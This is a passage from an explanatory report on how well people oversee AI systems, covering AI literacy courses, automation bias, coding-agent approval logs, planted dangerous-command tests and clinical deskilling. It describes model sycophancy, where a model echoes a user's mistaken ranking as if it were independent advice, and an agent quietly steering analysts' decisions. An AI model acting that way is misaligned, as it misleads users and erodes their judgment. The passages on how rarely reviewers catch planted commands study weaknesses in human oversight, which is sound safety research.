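Newer experiments have tested general AI literacy rather than experience with one system's failures. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied people who discussed a problem with a language model over several turns. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. If someone shows the model a mistaken ranking and asks for advice, the advice may repeat the mistake. It then looks like an independent second opinion, although it only reflects the person's own.

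Users' errors spread into the model's answers, which made both the advice and the users' final work worse. Teaching people about AI and how to prompt it reduced the model's direct copying of wrong rankings and improved its advice, but users' errors still influenced the model in other ways. Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that training may not be enough and that developers also need to change the systems.

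This result points to a real benefit of teaching people to write prompts. Better prompts can prevent some errors, so that nobody has to catch them. The share of all cases in which an AI error gets through is

(1 − q) × f

where q is the AI's accuracy and f is how often people follow wrong advice. If better prompts cut the AI's errors by a quarter, fewer errors get through as long as f does not rise by more than a third. For the claims clerk, who follows 40% of wrong advice, the benefit would disappear if the course raised that figure above about 53%. A course in prompting can therefore improve the final work even if it makes people somewhat less careful, but an employer has to measure both effects to know.

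Other results depend on what researchers count as success. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy course improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task, but it cites a 2025 preprint titled *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. Both findings can be true, because a student may ask better questions and still accept a wrong answer. Neither result shows whether trained people became better at separating right advice from wrong.

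### Choosing what to teach

Training in prompting mainly promotes the use of AI. It made BCG's consultants slightly better at work that suited GPT-4, and it can improve the advice people receive. Warnings are honest and easy to give, but the results from both the consultants and the Berlin students show that they may have little effect once a system starts giving plausible answers. The best evidence for teaching people to catch errors comes from training in which they encounter realistic errors, learn that they missed them, and have a way to check the next answer.

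For the claims clerk, such a course might consist of 40 old claims with known answers, some accompanied by wrong advice from the actual system. The clerk would decide each claim and then learn whether the advice was right. Much of the advice would need to be correct, because a clerk who sees mostly errors could do well by rejecting everything. The employer could compare how often the clerk followed right and wrong advice before and after the course, using different claims each time.

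This kind of training may reduce acceptance at first, as seeing a model's mistakes did in the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. The Berlin students' trust recovered, but they could not stop using the aid, so the result does not show that people would return to a system they were free to ignore. Employers who make AI optional may need to show staff the system's overall record alongside its failures, so that staff learn where to check it without concluding that it is useless.

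Language models also fail in more varied ways than the spacecraft aid, which could only miss a fault, raise a false alarm or give a wrong diagnosis. If experience of one kind of error protects people only against that kind, a course needs examples from the tasks its participants do, and new examples when the model changes. Staff who learned from the Kleding case to check GPT-4's reading of interview notes might now be checking work that a newer model does correctly, while overlooking mistakes no one has shown them.

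## What growing experience does to checking

Most people get to know an AI system by using it rather than by taking a course. As they gain experience, they could get better at catching its errors because they learn where it fails, or they could stop checking. Researchers have rarely followed the same people long enough to find out, so much of the evidence compares people who already differ in experience.

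### Knowledge of AI and reliance on it

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) made such a comparison in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of military aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice pictures with feedback, they judged ten more. They had seven or ten seconds for each of these, and some or all of the identifying features were hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

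They also gave each person a score for "AI background", which combined three measures:

- familiarity (40% of the score), based on whether the person had heard about AI from friends, the news or elsewhere
- experience (40%), based on programming experience and on whether the person had used a particular application and recognised it as AI
- knowledge (20%), based on two quiz questions so hard that only 25 people got full marks on both

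People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice an estimated 20% of the time. The figure rose to 25% for people with more background, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. On their account, people who know nothing about AI avoid it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot are aware of its limits.

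The fall in reliance at high scores is less certain than the rise before it. The 16% figure seems to be the published equation's prediction for a perfect score, which nobody achieved. For the highest actual scores, around 0.9 out of 1, the equation gives about 19%, nearly the same as for people with no background. In the equation, reliance peaks at a score of about 0.42, but at least three-quarters of participants scored lower. The raw averages peak at a much lower score, near the mean of 0.23. So it is unclear how much someone has to know before more knowledge goes with less reliance.

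Changed answers also include corrections as well as new mistakes, so a change is not necessarily a sign of overreliance. In an appendix, Horowitz and Kahn separate the two for people who had done badly in practice. Corrections rose from about 50% of these people's changes to nearly 70% as AI background increased, which suggests that those with more background were better at telling right advice from wrong. But participants correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, hardly better than guessing, so most had little basis for judging the advice.

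Each person in this study answered one survey, so the researchers compared people with different backgrounds rather than following anyone as they gained experience. A programmer and someone who has barely heard of AI probably also differ in occupation and interest in technology, and the analysis could control for only some differences, such as age and education. The curve therefore does not show that a beginner who starts using AI will first trust it too much and later become more careful. It also does not cover experience with a particular system, since this one was new to everyone.

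*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) has a similar limitation. It reports that people at the United States Military Academy had better-calibrated views of AI than the general public and were less prone to automation bias, and it suggests that training can reduce this bias. However, the academy selects its students, who may have differed from the public before any training.

### Experienced users of a coding agent

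Records of how people use coding agents come closer to showing how experience with one system affects checking. A coding agent is an AI program that can write software, run it and change files on a user's computer. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally required users to approve each action in advance unless they turned on automatic approval. Users could also interrupt the agent while it worked.

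More experienced users both approved everything automatically and interrupted the agent more often, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with about 750 sessions. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the work the agent does between starting on an instruction and stopping.

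These figures could mean that experienced users check less. The technology news site The Decoder wrote that these users "grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often". The share of sessions with no approvals doubled, and about 91% of turns still ran without interruption.

Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they supervise. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. The company argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, which does not require approving every step.

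The logs fit both explanations, because they record interruptions but not attention. Many interruptions also had little to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories.

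Most importantly, the logs don't record which errors users should have caught. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input. Suppose the agent makes a serious error in 10 of every 100 turns for new users and 20 of every 100 for experienced ones. Even if every interruption caught a serious error, new users would catch 5 of 10 (50%), while experienced users, who interrupt almost twice as often, would catch only 9 of 20 (45%).

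The most experienced users were also unusual. The analysis covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and appeared in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable had probably stopped using it long before reaching that number.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff seem to have intervened less because there was less need to, rather than because they had become less careful. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so a mistake that neither the employee nor Claude noticed could have counted as a success.

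Experience of the work may matter as much as experience of the tool. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied developers who used Cursor, another coding tool. Each additional standard deviation of work experience was associated with a 6% higher rate of accepting agent-written code, according to a summary by Plushcap. Senior developers may have scrutinised the code less, or they may have given better instructions and received better code. In support of the second explanation, RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that senior developers were more likely to plan before asking for code, and that people who planned first accepted more of it.

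In a newer analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic found that people who knew the subject of their task well succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors. A developer can use an agent every day without gaining that knowledge.

### What the approvals caught

When experienced users approve actions automatically, the oversight they give up depends on how many errors they would have caught by approving each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a direct test in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers work on code in a test environment. Once in each session, the company replaced an ordinary permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or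 more earlier requests.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of requests for permission. This alone does not show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan gives them something substantial to judge, although they may also reject one because they want something different rather than because they found a mistake.

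Anthropic published these results to promote a feature that replaces most approvals with an automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little at stake, so developers protecting their own code might do better. Even so, the test suggests that approving every action was a weak safeguard and that experienced users may lose little protection when they stop doing it. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for people who let the agent run and interrupt it, so it is still unknown whether watching works better.

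Another experiment tested whether professionals make their own choices when they work with an agent. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis. Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment* that the analysts evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and made five decisions, such as whether to measure crop yield by area or by money spent. Each decision had two reasonable options, and the researchers randomly chose which one the agent would favour without telling the analysts.

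The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. This is not an error rate, because both options were defensible. But if the agent had had no influence, they would have matched its random preference about half the time. A figure of 86% is what would result if the agent settled 72% of the decisions and the analysts made the rest independently:

0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.86

About half of the analysts surveyed later rated the final recommendation as more their own idea than the AI's. People who believe they made a choice themselves may see no reason to check whether the AI made it for them.

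### Attention and rare errors

Automation complacency is the failure to monitor a machine closely enough. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with monitoring for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

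Suppose the claims clerk also answers the telephone. The clerk will notice a call, but can't spot a wrong recommendation without checking it. If the last hundred recommendations were right, checking the next one closely seems to achieve little, while ignoring a caller causes an immediate problem. The clerk's attention therefore shifts to the telephone, and nothing seems wrong until the AI makes a serious mistake. In the forecasting experiments, seeing a model make errors put people off it, but an error the clerk overlooks cannot reduce the clerk's trust in the system.

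Working with agents can make this competition much more severe. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, but even diligent employees have to leave some of the output unread.

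Greater accuracy also makes it harder for reviewers to learn how an AI fails, because errors become rare. A reviewer who checks 200 outputs a day encounters 20 errors if the AI is right 90% of the time, but only 2 if it is right 99% of the time. If a reviewer needed to see 100 errors to learn how the system fails, that would take 5 working days with the less accurate AI and 50 with the more accurate one. The Berlin students became more careful after their training exposed them to failures, but people see few failures in everyday use of a very accurate system.

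The rarity of errors also changes what a sensible reviewer should do. Suppose a reviewer can catch 60% of errors while wrongly rejecting 5% of correct outputs, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.9. The table shows what happens if the reviewer's ability and readiness to reject outputs are the same for each AI.

| In 200 outputs | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
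| AI errors | 20 | 2 |
| Errors caught | 12 | 1.2 |
| Right outputs rejected | 9 | 9.9 |
| Share of overrides that are correct | 57% | 11% |

With the more accurate AI, the reviewer would make more correct decisions by accepting everything than by continuing to override so often. The best policy is to demand stronger evidence before rejecting an output. If missed errors and wrongly rejected outputs are equally harmful, signal detection theory says that the reviewer should reject an output only when

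likelihood of the evidence if the output is wrong / likelihood if it is right > q/(1 − q)

where q is the AI's accuracy. The right-hand side is 9 for the 90%-accurate AI and 99 for the 99%-accurate one. Under the usual assumption that the evidence follows normal curves, a reviewer who applied this rule perfectly would catch 42% of the first AI's errors and only 7% of the second's. Rarer errors can therefore go unnoticed at a higher rate even if the reviewer pays full attention and loses no skill. To justify catching 42% of errors from the more accurate AI, a missed error would have to be 11 times as harmful as a wrongly rejected output.

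In the test with planted commands, people refused fewer dangerous commands after a long run of ordinary requests, which fits this prediction. But they may also have been tired, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the people who clicked through quickly. Research on visual search has found a similar pattern, the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

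A reviewer can miss a larger share of errors and still let fewer through. In the example, the reviewer who catches 12 of the less accurate AI's 20 errors misses 8, while someone who catches none of the more accurate AI's errors misses only 2. But the remaining errors may be especially harmful, or the AI may become less accurate when its developer updates it or when it is used on unfamiliar cases. A reviewer who has reasonably stopped expecting mistakes may then be slow to notice the change.

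### Loss of skill

People who stop doing a task themselves may also lose the ability to check it. Doctors have studied this in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Some growths are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so one measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unassisted colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

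This matters for oversight because a doctor who finds fewer growths unaided may also find fewer of those the AI overlooks. The study did not measure this directly, because the examinations it compared were done without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the study did not assign examinations at random and that seasonal changes, longer trends or differences between patients could explain the fall.

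A newer trial in Norway found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more.

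| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyps of at least 5 mm) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors (polyps of at least 5 mm) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they were using it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors' performance afterwards was not significantly different from their performance at the start. The AI made no significant difference to experienced doctors at any stage.

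The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The confidence interval for Norway's experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, close to the 6-point fall in Poland. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and gains from nearly two years of practice might have hidden some loss of skill. Several of them also did very few examinations in the last stage.

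Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that more research was needed to confirm the Polish result, but people who use AI should be aware that they risk losing some of their skills. He added there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

AI may affect doctors differently when they learn with it from the start. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of doctors who had trained with and without AI, and found that those trained with it did better on measures of quality. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily account for the result. Still, it suggests that AI can help beginners learn what to look for, whereas experienced doctors already have a skill to lose.
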